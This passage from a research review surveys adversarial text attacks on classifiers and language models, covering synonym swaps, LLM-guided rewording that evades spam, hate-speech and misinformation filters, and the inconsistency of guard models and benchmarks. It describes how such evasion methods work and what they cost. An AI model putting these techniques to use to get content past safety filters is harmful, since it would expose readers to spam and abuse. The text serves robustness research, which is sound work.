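They then built a two-step defence. During training, they added copies of the texts with important words replaced by random neighbours. When the model was in use, they made eight randomly reworded copies of each incoming text, ran BERT on all of them and added up the scores. The training step reduced TextFooler's success rate on news topics from 85% to 52%, and the rewording step reduced it to about 4%. Accuracy on unaltered texts fell by less than one percentage point.

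The 4% figure comes from attacking the retrained model on its own, then applying the rewording step to the finished examples. TextFooler therefore couldn't search for words that survive the rewording. Hauser and colleagues acknowledge that an attack on the whole system still has to be tried. They expect it to remain difficult because random rewording would make the search less reliable, but their experiment can't confirm this.

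### The labels that readers give

Dyrmishi and colleagues ran nine word-level attacks on classifiers of film and business reviews, then surveyed 378 people about more than 3,000 original and altered texts of up to 50 words. Each person first read five altered texts and five unrelated originals in random order, without being told which were which, and labeled each one positive or negative. Later, they compared altered texts with their originals and rated how well the meaning survived, from 1 ("no") to 4 ("yes").

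The table gives the results for five of the attacks, including a faster version of the genetic attack, and the average for all nine.

| Texts | Right label | Suspected of alteration | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Originals | 88.8% | 21.4% | – |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| Genetic attack | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
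| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.7 |
| All nine attacks | 71.9% | 60.3% | 2.11 |

Readers gave 28% of the altered texts the wrong label, but they also mislabeled 11% of the originals, so the attacks account for about 17 percentage points. Results varied widely between attacks. For TextFooler, readers' accuracy was not significantly lower than for the originals. For BAE, it was close to the 50% expected from guessing, so many of the texts counted as successes for BAE no longer have a clear right answer.

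The survey included equal numbers of lightly and heavily altered texts, a mix that attacks don't normally produce. This probably matters little for the labels, because the number of changed words had no measurable effect on them. Readers were more suspicious of texts with more changed words, but their suspicion depended even more on how clear the meaning was. They suspected 87% of the altered texts whose meaning they found unclear and only 26% of those they found very clear. All the readers knew that some texts might be computer-altered, so people reading their email or a news feed would probably notice fewer changes.

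In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) tested whether people could find better replacements than the programs, which produce many poor ones. Forty-three crowd workers changed single words in film reviews and saw after each attempt how the classifier, RoBERTa, responded. They fooled it on 86% of reviews when they could use any words, but on only 49% when they had to preserve meaning and grammar.

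Another group of readers then judged the sentiment of the altered reviews. Only 58% of the crowd workers' successful examples kept the original sentiment, compared with 93% of TextFooler's. The crowd workers needed about 11 queries per valid success, against 515 for TextFooler, but their texts were no more natural. People also find it hard to change a classifier's prediction one word at a time without changing how readers judge the text, so the poor quality of synonym attacks is only partly due to the programs.

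### Same label, different meaning

Hauser and colleagues estimate that about 4% of TextFooler's successful attacks are valid, while readers in the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues gave the right label to 85.9% of its texts. If an attack flips the model's label on 85 of 100 texts, it has found three or four valid examples by the lower figure and about 73 by the higher one.

The two results are compatible because one is about whether every replacement preserves meaning and the other is about whether the text keeps its label. Hauser and colleagues count an attack as invalid if even one replacement is bad. But a review usually shows the writer's opinion in several places, so readers can still recognise a complaint when one word in it has been badly replaced.

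Readers can still label an altered text correctly when a replaced word has changed its meaning. One review in the experiment by Mozes and colleagues wondered how big stars could appear in "one of the dullest movies" ever made. TextFooler changed "dullest" to "neatest", which means almost the opposite, yet readers of the full review gave it the most negative rating possible. In the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, readers also labeled TextFooler's texts almost as well as the originals, but their average rating for preserved meaning was only 2.47 out of 4.

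Robust accuracy measures how often a model gives the right label on attacked texts, so an altered review is a valid test of a sentiment classifier if its sentiment stays the same. By this standard, most of TextFooler's successes count. In the experiment by Mozes and colleagues, it flipped RoBERTa's label on 99% of the reviews, and about 93% of those reviews kept their sentiment, excluding a few that readers rated exactly neutral. RoBERTa was therefore wrong on roughly nine out of ten. The title *BERT is Robust!* overstates the result if "robust" means that the model gives the right label.

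The findings on meaning refute the claim that these attacks only swap synonyms. They also matter for proofs that rely on synonym lists. If a list includes words that change the right answer, the proof can certify a wrong one.

### What the attacker needs readers to understand

Outside the laboratory, attackers usually want their text to affect a reader. *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (2026) criticises most attack studies for defining success as misclassification and paying little attention to whether people still recognise the harmful intent. How much of the original meaning the altered text must keep depends on the attacker's goal.

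Someone who posts hate speech needs the message to remain hateful, so getting "I hate" past a filter by changing it to "I love" gains them nothing. But the exact meaning can change, since one insult may hurt as much as another, and the text need not look natural. *The Limits of Adversarial Text Attacks*, Dyrmishi's blog post about the survey, points out that human moderators will recognise offensive language even if it looks altered. That protects the person targeted only if a moderator reads the post first. For hate speech, then, the relevant test is whether readers would still label the text hateful.

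A phishing email has to meet a higher standard because the recipient must both understand what to click and believe the message is genuine. A garbled instruction or odd phrasing can ruin it. Fake news must preserve a particular false claim. Dyrmishi and colleagues describe an attack that got a false story past a detector by changing its proper nouns, but the result mentioned a "Donald Hobo", and few readers would believe it. Readers suspected 60% of altered texts, which is a real limit on using these attacks for phishing and fake news.

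But a high share of invalid examples protects a defender less than it seems to. Researchers usually run an attack once on each text and count every output, while a scammer can read several versions, discard the clumsy ones and correct the rest by hand. Invalid examples distort a measurement of the model's error rate, but they only slow an attacker down, as long as a usable version turns up.

### Attacks written by language models

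Dyrmishi's post notes that the survey predates the surge in large language models, which write much more fluently than the programs it tested. In *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) kept the usual word-by-word search but had the language model ChatGLM propose synonyms that suit the sentence. They also barred changes to names and pronouns. Readers gave the right label to 89.1% of the successful examples, compared with 90.2% of the originals, and suspected only 13.0% of the successful examples of being computer-altered. For TextFooler under the same limits, 78.3% got the right label and 56.5% were suspected.

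The attack produced better texts but succeeded less often. It fooled BERT on 25.5% of short film reviews, 42.3% of business reviews and 53.7% of long film reviews. These rates are still well above the 5% to 14% that Morris and colleagues found on the same kinds of reviews with their strict limits. BERT therefore seemed robust under those limits partly because there were few good replacement words to choose from. Only two people judged the texts, so the estimates of validity are rough.

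Some recent researchers use a language model as the judge. Guo and colleagues had GPT-4o label short film reviews altered by their own attack and by four older attacks. GPT-4o's label matched the original for only 61% to 66% of them, although it labeled 91.5% of the unaltered reviews correctly. This could mean that the attacks changed the sentiment of many reviews, or that texts made to fool BERT also fooled GPT-4o. Only human readers can show which explanation is right.

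A model that judges similarity can also be too lenient. In *From Insight to Exploit*, one language model rewrites whole messages and another scores how similar each rewrite is to the original. The researchers inspected spam messages that a simpler version of their method had produced with Llama 3 and found that many were much shorter than the originals and contained only fragments of them. The Llama model that checked these messages had still given them high similarity scores.

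Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough recent test with human readers, reported in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*. They targeted a classifier meant to distinguish true accounts of personal experiences from invented ones. Crowd workers and the language model Llama 3.3 rewrote whole accounts, with up to ten attempts each, to change how the classifier labelled them without changing their meaning. A separate group of 349 people then rated how realistically each version followed from a short summary of the story.

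Llama's versions scored as well as the originals in these ratings, so the researchers kept all of them. The crowd workers' versions scored worse, and the researchers dropped the 70 lowest-rated of 293. Among the remaining texts, the classifier labeled 91% of the invented accounts as true after Llama's changes, compared with 53% after the crowd workers' changes. It labeled only 4% of the true accounts as invented after Llama's changes, compared with 52% after the crowd workers' changes.

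These attacks could change whole sentences, so their success rates can't be compared directly with those of word replacement. The test of meaning was also loose, because a rewritten account could match a three-sentence summary and still lose details. In a story about a day out with a niece, Llama left out that the writer had picked her up at around nine in the morning, the kind of detail a lie detector might need. Even when the researchers asked Llama only to paraphrase the accounts, 35% of the invented ones passed as true on the first attempt, compared with 54% when the prompt stated that goal.

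## Reworded inputs in moderation, misinformation detection and medicine

Researchers have reworded not only film reviews but also the inputs of spam filters, misinformation detectors and medical question-answering systems, where mistakes can matter much more. Some studies searched for wording that makes a model fail, as an attacker would. Others paraphrased texts or swapped terms without using the model's responses to choose the changes, which is closer to how people's wording normally varies.

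### Spam, abuse and false claims

*From Insight to Exploit*, a paper from November 2025, describes attacks on GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, two large language models from 2024. The researchers used each model as a filter for spam, hateful tweets, toxic comments and false political statements. In their main attack, the attacker sees only the filter's label. One language model explains why the filter flagged a text, turns the explanation into instructions, rewrites the text accordingly, and scores the result for similarity to the original. The process repeats for up to eight rounds if the filter still flags the text or the similarity score is too low.

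The researchers also ran an older method, PromptAttack, in which a language model follows fixed instructions to change the text, for example by adding typing errors, swapping in synonyms or paraphrasing. The model receives no information about why the filter flagged the text. The table shows how often each method's changes made a filter misclassify text it had originally classified correctly.

| Task | Texts | Guided search, GPT-4o | Guided search, Llama-3-70B | Unguided rewording, either model |
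| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spam text messages | 100 | 51.5% | 63.5% | 0–1% |
| Spam, second collection | 300 | 47.4% | 61.3% | 0% |
| Hateful or offensive tweets | 100 | 96.8% | 98.9% | 0–1% |
| Toxic comments | 100 | 75.0% | 86.0% | 0% |
| False political statements | 100 | 65.5% | 100% | 0–1% |

With about 100 texts, a measured rate of 50% could easily be off by ten points, and a measured rate of 0% could mean a true rate of up to about 3%. The gap between the two methods is far larger than these errors.

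Many of the successful attacks on abusive text did not cause real errors, though. In the published examples, the attacking model was instructed to remove hateful or offensive language. One tweet insulted a woman and rated her out of ten, but the rewritten version said only that "this person is a 6", and a filter that lets this through has made no obvious mistake. The researchers acknowledge that their rewritten hate speech and toxic comments often seem less aggressive. The rewriting also changed the meaning of some false statements. The claim that a congressman was "responsible for" a loan guarantee to a failed company became the claim that he "supported" it.

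The spam results are more convincing, because a spammer doesn't care about tone as long as the recipient responds. One message urged people to call a phone number about an important customer service announcement. The rewritten version was a polite note about a change in billing, with a request to call the same number. In other messages, the attacking model replaced links and numbers with placeholders. A spammer would have to put the real ones back, and the filter might then detect them.

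The attack cost seven cents per text on average against GPT-4o. With a 47% success rate, each spam message that gets through costs about 15 cents, and a spammer can send it to many people. Asking a language model to paraphrase every message before classifying it restored the right label for only about a quarter of the spam that had fooled GPT-4o. Random rewording had worked much better against TextFooler in Hauser and colleagues' experiment, probably because TextFooler's successes depend on a few particular words, while these messages were entirely new.

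### Misinformation detectors and a limit of 50 tries

An attacker who submits thousands of versions of a post may lose their account before one gets through. Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024), in *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, therefore allowed only 50 tries per text, based on estimates that social media sites accept 10 to 100 posts a day from one user. They attacked detectors of propaganda, false claims, rumours and extremely partisan news. The detectors were two versions of Google's Gemma model from 2024, BERT and an older recurrent network.

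The method uses a language model to rephrase each part of the text in a more formal or informal style, then breaks the result into separate changes. For example, "rise of food prices" might become "surge in food prices", and "discontent" might become "unease". It tries these changes one at a time, keeps the five versions that most reduce the detector's confidence, and adds further changes to those. A simpler variant submits the rephrased passages whole. The table shows how often each attack changed BERT's classification within 50 tries.

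| Task | Average length in words | BERT-Attack | Separate changes | Whole rephrasings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Propaganda | 24 | 34.6% | 38.7% | 56.3% |
| Fact-checking | 41 | 30.9% | 44.4% | 64.4% |
| Rumours | 320 | 5.3% | 14.2% | 17.1% |
| Partisan news | 709 | 0% | 18.5% | 30.0% |

BERT-Attack needs one query per word to find out which words matter, so when queries are limited, it runs out on a long news article before it has replaced anything. Limiting queries therefore defends against word-by-word attacks on long texts, but it works less well against attackers who start with a fluent paraphrase. The larger detectors were not reliably harder to fool than BERT.

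Two linguists compared altered texts from the new method and from the best older one, without knowing which was which. When they had a preference, they chose the new method's version as closer in meaning 64% to 75% of the time, depending on the task. This shows that the new method distorts texts less than the older attacks, but not how often it preserves the original claim. BERT-Attack had set a low standard. In one example, it replaced the newspaper name "Guardian" with "forward".

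All these attacks used the detector's numerical score, which people posting on a real platform usually can't see, though the spam attacks on GPT-4o succeeded without one.

### Guard models that change their minds

A guard model can also give different verdicts on the same content when nobody is attacking it. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, tested six guard models that score another model's answers for safety from 0 to 1, where anything below 0.5 counts as unsafe. One guard gave the harmless refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a score of 0.98 but rated another harmless refusal, "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations", unsafe at 0.41.

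For the main test, a small language model wrote several paraphrases of each answer and discarded any it judged to differ in meaning. It did not look for paraphrases that would fool the guard. Pinneri and Louizos counted a flip if at least one paraphrase received a different label from the original answer. They counted flips separately for answers that the guard first rated confidently unsafe (0.25 or less), confidently safe (0.75 or more) or in between.

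Pinneri and Louizos then trained the guards, without human labels, to give all paraphrases of an answer similar scores. The training sets one target score for each group of paraphrases and penalises the guard for every score that differs from it. Using the average as the target pushed scores towards "safe" and reduced accuracy, so they instead chose the target based on the shape of the distribution. If a few paraphrases score much higher than the rest, the target is the 25th percentile. For example, if four paraphrases score 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.90, the average is 0.34 but the target is about 0.14, so training pulls the one high score down towards the others.

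The table gives flip rates before and after this training. The average rate covers all three groups, and accuracy comes from a separate test with human safety labels.

| Guard model (parameters) | Flips, first rated unsafe | Flips, first rated safe | Average flips, before → after training | Accuracy, before → after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA Guard 3 (8 billion) | 50.0% | 0.25% | 44.5% → 24.7% | 72.5% → 74.5% |
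| LLaMA Guard 3 (1 billion) | 75.0% | 0.80% | 50.9% → 18.2% | 68.7% → 72.0% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 (8 billion) | 60.0% | 0.06% | 27.9% → 9.1% | 80.8% → 82.9% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 (2 billion) | 35.7% | 0.77% | 28.4% → 15.2% | 79.9% → 79.8% |
| ShieldGemma (9 billion) | 38.9% | 0.58% | 29.8% → 15.7% | 47.7% → 49.1% |
| ShieldGemma (2 billion) | 53.1% | 0.49% | 35.0% → 6.5% | 48.0% → 49.1% |

The high flip rates among answers first rated unsafe are weak evidence that rewording gets harmful answers past a guard, because rates of exactly 50%, 60% and 75% suggest that the group was small. Some of these answers may also have been harmless ones that the guard had misjudged, in which case a flip to "safe" corrects an error. The test measures consistency, so a guard can score well on it and still be wrong. After training, the smaller ShieldGemma model had the lowest average flip rate of the six,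 but it was right only about half the time on the accuracy test.

Pinneri and Louizos also tried styles absent from the guards' training, including legal jargon and pirate talk. They conclude that the improvement extends to these styles, but their results for two of the larger guards are mixed. Among answers first rated unsafe, the share of ratings that flipped fell from 58% to 37% for LLaMA Guard and from 20% to 17% for Granite Guardian. Among answers first rated safe, it rose from 6% to 10% for LLaMA Guard and from 19% to 27% for Granite Guardian, so both guards raised more false alarms.

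### Drug names as true synonyms

Word-level attacks on medical text can avoid bad synonyms by swapping a drug's generic and brand names. Global Health NOW's *Why Do Prescription Drugs Have Such Crazy Names* (2024) explains that a drug has a generic name for worldwide use, such as ibuprofen, and may also have a brand name, such as Advil. Both names refer to the same drug, so replacing one with the other should not change the correct answer to a medical question. Choosing substitutes by their closeness in a word-vector space is riskier, because two different painkillers could easily be neighbours, and swapping them could make a safe prescription dangerous.

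Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*, swapped drug names in questions from two medical exam collections, using pairs of names annotated by physicians. The models' performance fell by 1% to 10%, possibly because the original questions had appeared in their training data. A model that has memorised a question may do worse when a familiar name is replaced, which would mean that its original score overstated its medical knowledge.

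Even replacing a drug's generic name with its brand name can remove a clue to the answer. Many generic names have an ending that reveals the type of drug, such as "-pril" or "-olol", which the brand name may hide. *When a model reads a drug's class from its name* (2026), from the research institute Ai2, reports that the institute's Olmo 3 model seemed to rely on such clues for 12% to 18% of the drugs tested. For another 51% to 59%, the model showed little sign of specific knowledge about the drug. A wrong answer after the swap can therefore reflect missing knowledge as well as sensitivity to wording.

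Both brand and generic drug names appear in ordinary conversations with chatbots. In *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), an audit of mental-health advice from language models, replies that mentioned the antidepressant sertraline used the brand name Zoloft 35% of the time when people asked for themselves and 17% of the time when clinicians asked.

### Medical questions and research papers

A more recent test found almost no effect from brand names. *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (Roy Choudhury, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about a table of 159 cancer-trial records. The language model Qwen3.8-27B turns each question into a database query, and the system matches names in the question to names in the table. The researchers reworded questions using lower case, brand names, disease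 abbreviations or shorthand for drug classes, without searching for wordings that caused errors. These changes shifted the share of answers that exactly matched the reference by between −0.3 and +1.3 percentage points. A single typing error in a medical term lowered it by 5.9 points.

The system's stability may come from matching brand names to generic names, since a query for "Opdivo" finds nothing in a table that lists only "nivolumab". Removing this step did not measurably reduce accuracy on 300 unaltered questions, but the researchers did not repeat the brand-name test without it, so the reason for the stability is uncertain. The result also provides little evidence about chatbots that answer medical questions from memory.

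*BioPulse-QA* (2026) tested four models, including GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1, on questions about drug labels, clinical trials and medical guidelines. The researchers scored answers from 0 to 1 by how well they matched the correct ones. Paraphrasing the questions changed the scores by between −0.085 and +0.15. In twelve comparisons, the score rose seven times and fell four times, which looks more like random variation than a steady loss. Typing errors in questions about drug labels made no difference to any of the four models. Such errors may do more damage in a database system, where a misspelt name can fail to match any record.

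Alkaeed (2026), in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, reaches a more worrying conclusion, but on weaker evidence. Alkaeed tested GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and three medical models, all several years old or based on older designs, on 100 exam questions for each kind of change. Alkaeed reports that restructuring sentences lowered accuracy from 98–99% to 94–95%, but the closest figures in the results table are shares of valid responses, and it isn't clear that every valid response was correct. Replacing medical terms with synonyms lowered this share to about 96%. Some of the synonyms were good, such as "pyrexia" for "fever", but others were poor, such as "stethoscope" for "auscultation" (listening to the sounds of the body).

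The largest test, reported in *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations* (Ming, Menke and colleagues, 2026), involved a model that labels research papers by type, such as randomised trial or case report. People who review medical evidence use these labels to find studies, so a wrong label can leave a relevant trial out of a review. Ming and colleagues replaced medical terms in the descriptions of 33,205 papers, again without searching for replacements that would fool the model.

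The mildest change replaced a term with a true synonym, such as "colorectal cancer" with "large intestine cancer". A stronger one replaced it with a different disease, such as bladder cancer. This changes the meaning but not the study design, so a randomised trial is still a randomised trial. The harshest test replaced every such term with a different one and also deleted, inserted or swapped words at random. The model then missed 25.4% of the labels it had previously got right, and its overall score, which also accounts for wrongly added labels, fell from 0.668 to 0.573. Synonyms alone had a smaller effect, and replacing 30% of the terms with synonyms had little effect.

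The model had learned to associate topics with types of study. In one case, it missed a trial whose description contained the word "randomized" because terms about eye surgery influenced the result too much. Ming and colleagues retrained it with medical terms replaced by general markers, such as "chemical" or "disorder", in half of the papers. In the harshest test, the retrained model lost a smaller share of its correct labels, 20.6%, and its score on unaltered papers stayed at 0.668. For randomised trials, the drop in the score almost halved, from 0.192 to 0.101.

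### Answers based on a supplied text

Many systems look up documents and give them to a language model, which is supposed to base its answer on them. Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, kept the document fixed and searched for rewordings of the user's question that made the answer unfaithful to it. A second model accepted a rewording only if it and the original question implied each other. Sharma and colleagues tested ten models on three collections of questions.

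In their strongest attack on commercial models, a language model proposes equivalent questions, a judge scores each answer for signs of hallucination, and the search continues from the question with the worst answer. The results for GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, were:

| Source text | Faithful answers, original questions | Faithful answers, searched rewordings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Financial documents | 94% | 72% |
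| General topics | 100% | 76% |
| Deliberately false texts | 72% | 22% |

The last row may overstate harm. A faithful answer to a question about a false text repeats the falsehood, so a model that relies on its own knowledge can fail the test by giving a true answer. The financial questions are a better guide to harm. On those, the attack succeeded on about a quarter of the answers that had been faithful.

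"Hallucination" here also includes failures other than invented facts. Across the commercial models, 29% of the failures under this attack involved faulty reasoning, 23% involved refusing or hedging, and only 11% contained unsupported or fabricated material. A needless refusal can be a serious failure in an emergency, but it is less likely to mislead the user than a wrong answer is.

Replacing words one at a time worked much less well than rewording the whole input. On financial questions to Llama 3.1 8B, a synonym search never succeeded, while a search over whole rewordings succeeded 34% of the time. On false texts, the rates were 11% and 61%. Two people checked 150 cases and mostly agreed with the automatic judge about which questions were equivalent. They agreed with it more closely about which answers were unfaithful. Sharma and colleagues left out the largest reasoning models because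 of the cost, so their results don't show how the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

### Accidental and deliberate rewording

In most of these experiments, how the researchers chose the new wording mattered more than the rewording itself. The attacks on GPT-4o show this most directly because they used the same texts and the same filter. Unguided rewording succeeded at most about 1% of the time, while guided search succeeded 47% to 97% of the time, although many of the rewritten hateful texts were no longer hateful. The medical comparison is less direct because it spans different tasks. Rewording without a search usually raised or lowered scores by a few points, while GPT-5-mini scored at least 22 points lower on questions reworded through a search. Guard models are an exception, since some flipped often under paraphrases chosen without a search. But this measure is harsher than an average,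 because a single discordant paraphrase in a group counted as a flip.

Small changes in average scores can hide many changed answers. If rewording makes five right answers wrong and five wrong answers right, accuracy stays the same even though ten answers have changed. Roy Choudhury and colleagues report only the net change, as does *BioPulse-QA*. A hospital that wants to know whether two doctors who word the same question differently will get the same answer also needs the number of changed answers.

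For someone who asks an honest question, ordinary mistakes are probably a bigger problem than unlucky wording. Roy Choudhury and colleagues tested wording on 300 questions, and the system's answers matched the reference exactly only 62% of the time even with the original wording. Brand names and abbreviations added almost nothing to that error rate. These results are averages, so they don't rule out a rare phrasing that produces a dangerous answer.

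A spammer faces different odds because they can keep the versions that work. If a filter lets through 47% of messages after a guided search for rewordings, someone who starts with five different messages has about a 96% chance of getting at least one through, assuming the outcomes are independent. Before the rewording, GPT-4o caught at least 95% of the spam.

A scam that gets past a filter causes harm only if someone reads it, believes it and acts on it, and a wrong medical answer causes harm only if a doctor or patient relies on it. These experiments measured labels and answers, so they can't show how often either kind of harm would occur. No clinician used Roy Choudhury and colleagues' system during the study, so nobody could catch a wrong answer or act on one.

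## Fixed benchmarks compared with attackers who adapt

A spammer whose message gets caught can rewrite it and try again. Many published robustness scores come from fixed benchmarks, which don't include such retries.

A fixed benchmark is a list of altered inputs that stays the same for every model. Researchers build one by attacking some existing models and filtering the results. Testing a new model takes a single pass over the list, which uses little compute and makes models easy to compare.

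### How researchers build the list

*Adversarial GLUE* (2021) introduced a benchmark usually called AdvGLUE. Wang, Xu and colleagues took texts from five tasks in GLUE, a standard collection of language tests that includes sentiment and entailment. They used these texts to attack BERT, its successor RoBERTa, and several RoBERTa models combined. The attacks included TextFooler, BERT-Attack, and methods that misspell words or change whole sentences.

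Wang and colleagues kept an example only if it fooled all three models, including the two it wasn't made for. Word-level examples also had to leave at least 85% of the words unchanged. Five crowd workers then labeled each remaining example, and it stayed in if at least four gave the original label. The researchers also added examples from human-written collections, for a total of 4,978 test items.

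The filters removed roughly nine out of ten successful attacks. On sentiment, filtering cut TextFooler's success rate from 95% to 9%. Detailed figures from Wang and colleagues show that automatic filters removed 60% to 80% of the examples before anyone read them, because the examples didn't fool all three models or changed too many words. Wang and colleagues attribute the loss to changed meanings and misled readers, which would fit the estimate by Hauser and colleagues that at least 96% of synonym attacks are invalid, but doesn't account for these automatic removals. If the automatic filters remove 70 of 100 examples and readers reject 18 of the other 30, then 12 survive. Readers have then rejected 60% of what they saw, which is a high share but well below 90%.

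ELECTRA, a model that nobody had attacked while building AdvGLUE, averaged 93.2 out of 100 on the ordinary GLUE tests and 41.7 on AdvGLUE. DeBERTa, the best model tested, fell from 92.7 to 60.9. Most of AdvGLUE consists of texts on which attacks had already fooled other models, so these scores do not measure robust accuracy. But they show that models built in different ways share many of the same weaknesses.

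*PromptRobust*, a 2023 benchmark, tests language models with altered instructions. For example, the researchers changed the instruction to classify a film review rather than the review itself, so a single alteration can spoil the answers to many reviews. They used seven attacks to produce 4,788 altered instructions and measured how far performance fell relative to the original wording. Word-level attacks lowered performance the most. TextFooler and BERT-Attack reduced it by 31% and 33% on average, compared with 17% and 21% for two attacks that misspell words.

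*PromptBench* (2023), a software library for testing language models, offers ready-made altered instructions. Other researchers can reuse them and skip the search, which took an average of about 100 passes through the test data per instruction.

### Why the scores run high

An altered text works best against the model the attacker used to find it. In Li, Chen and colleagues' tests, BERT-Attack usually succeeded when aimed directly at LLaMA-2, but only 8.7% of the reviews it had altered to fool BERT also fooled LLaMA-2. A tester who used the reviews altered for BERT as a fixed benchmark would have concluded that LLaMA-2 withstands about 91% of attacks.

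*PromptRobust* tested GPT-4 with instructions made to attack ChatGPT, because attacking GPT-4 directly would have cost too much. Performance fell by 8% on average for GPT-4 and 18% for ChatGPT. We can't tell from these two numbers whether GPT-4 was more robust or the instructions were fitted to ChatGPT's particular weak points. AdvGLUE reduces this problem by keeping only examples that fool three models. ELECTRA even scored lower on AdvGLUE than RoBERTa, one of the models under attack. But an example that fools BERT and its close relatives may have no effect on a model built years later.

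Published items can also end up in a later model's training data, either because a developer adds them on purpose or because they are on web pages the developer collects. The model can then learn the right answers to those items without becoming more robust to new ones. Wang and colleagues tried to prevent this by hiding about 90% of their test items, so researchers must submit their model to get a score on them. Scores on the remaining public items don't have this protection.

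Even a well-matched and secret list doesn't measure what happens when an attacker keeps trying. Once a model withstands an item, the tester moves on to the next text, but a real attacker would change the wording and try again. Suppose a model withstands 95% of the items on a list, and each new attempt on a text has an independent 5% chance of success. An attacker who makes 50 attempts then has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. The true figure could be lower because attempts on the same text are rarely independent, but it could also be higher if the attacker learns from each failure.

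### Guard models on public and new prompts

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten freely available guard models with one to nine billion parameters. Most of the 1,445 test prompts came from public collections, and Young added 145 that no guard could have seen in training. A guard was right if it blocked a harmful prompt or allowed a harmless one. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard had the highest overall accuracy, but it was right on 91.0% of the public prompts and only 33.8% of the new ones.

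Young lists separate scores for nine of the guards, and all nine did worse on the new prompts, by between 6.5 and 57.2 percentage points. Young's conclusion that every model generalises poorly is too broad, because the public set included 500 harmless conversations, while only ten of the new prompts were harmless. A guard that lets nearly everything through gets most of the harmless conversations right, so it scores much better on the public set even if it catches the same share of harmful prompts in both.

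The last two columns of the table give the share of harmful prompts that each guard caught, calculated from Young's totals. The shares are ranges because the totals don't show how each guard handled the ten harmless new prompts.

| Guard model (parameters) | Right, all public prompts | Right, all new prompts | Caught, harmful public | Caught, harmful new |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3Guard (8 billion) | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
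| WildGuard (7 billion) | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 (8 billion) | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| ShieldGemma (9 billion) | 57.5% | 29.7% | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 (5 billion) | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| LLaMA Guard 3 (8 billion) | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

The drop is large for the three guards with the best public scores but mostly or entirely disappears for the other three. LLaMA Guard caught roughly a fifth of the harmful prompts from each source, so almost all of its 26-point drop in accuracy comes from the missing harmless conversations.

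The best guards may have seen the public prompts in training, though Young acknowledges that the results can't prove it. The new prompts were also subtler, since most look like ordinary professional questions, while the public collections contain many openly harmful requests. Young wrote the new prompts expecting certain styles to succeed, and with only 145 of them, the scores could be off by about eight points. These doubts affect the explanation for the drop more than the practical lesson, since a drop of more than 50 points is far outside that margin. A developer who picked Qwen3Guard for its 91% score would have badly overestimated how well it handles harmful requests of this kind.

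Young also varied the instructions that tell a guard how to do its job. Qwen3Guard's accuracy changed by only one percentage point across seven versions, which Young interprets as a sign that it understands harm instead of matching patterns. That interpretation is hard to reconcile with Qwen3Guard's result on the new prompts. Most prompts in the instruction test were public, and a guard that has learned to recognise them can do so under any instructions.

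Nobody adjusted the new prompts in response to the guards' verdicts, so this was still a fixed test. An attacker who could see the verdicts and try again would probably have done better.

### Consistency without an attacker

A model can also fail on close variants of a question when nobody is trying to fool it. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured how often leading models give the right answer every time. Their benchmark has 136 families of four similar questions that most people find easy. Questions within a family may differ in names, clause order or picture. They collected six answers to each question from 18 models.

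For each question, they calculated the chance that four answers drawn from the six would all be right. If *c* of the six are right, this is

$$\text{pass}^4 = \binom{c}{4} \Big/ \binom{6}{4}$$

A single wrong answer reduces a question's score to 5/15, or one third. The score for a family is the product of the scores for its four questions, so it requires 16 right answers. If a model answers three questions perfectly and makes one mistake on the fourth, it has given 23 right answers out of 24, or 96%, but its family score is 33%.

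The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Their family scores averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% for a version of Google's Gemini 4 to 92.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Astra was right on 97.8% of single tries. If its errors had been spread at random across all the questions, its family score would have been only about 70%. The actual score is higher because the errors cluster. On average across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and the rest from questions it sometimes got right.

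The models also tended to fail the same questions. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, although they rarely failed the other three.

These results measure consistency, not resistance to attack. The family score has the same form as robust accuracy, since one failure in the group loses the point, but it covers 16 answers instead of billions of possible texts. Some variants also change the correct answer, so a family is not a perturbation set. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one earlier model had failed, so the scores don't estimate error rates on everyday questions. About three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading images. On families without images, the nine best models scored between 83% and 97%.

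People got 91% right, but this score can't be compared with the 86% because they answered only one question from each family, once each. Kelly and colleagues did protect their list against the training problem by keeping 432 of the 544 questions private.

### When a failed attack proves little

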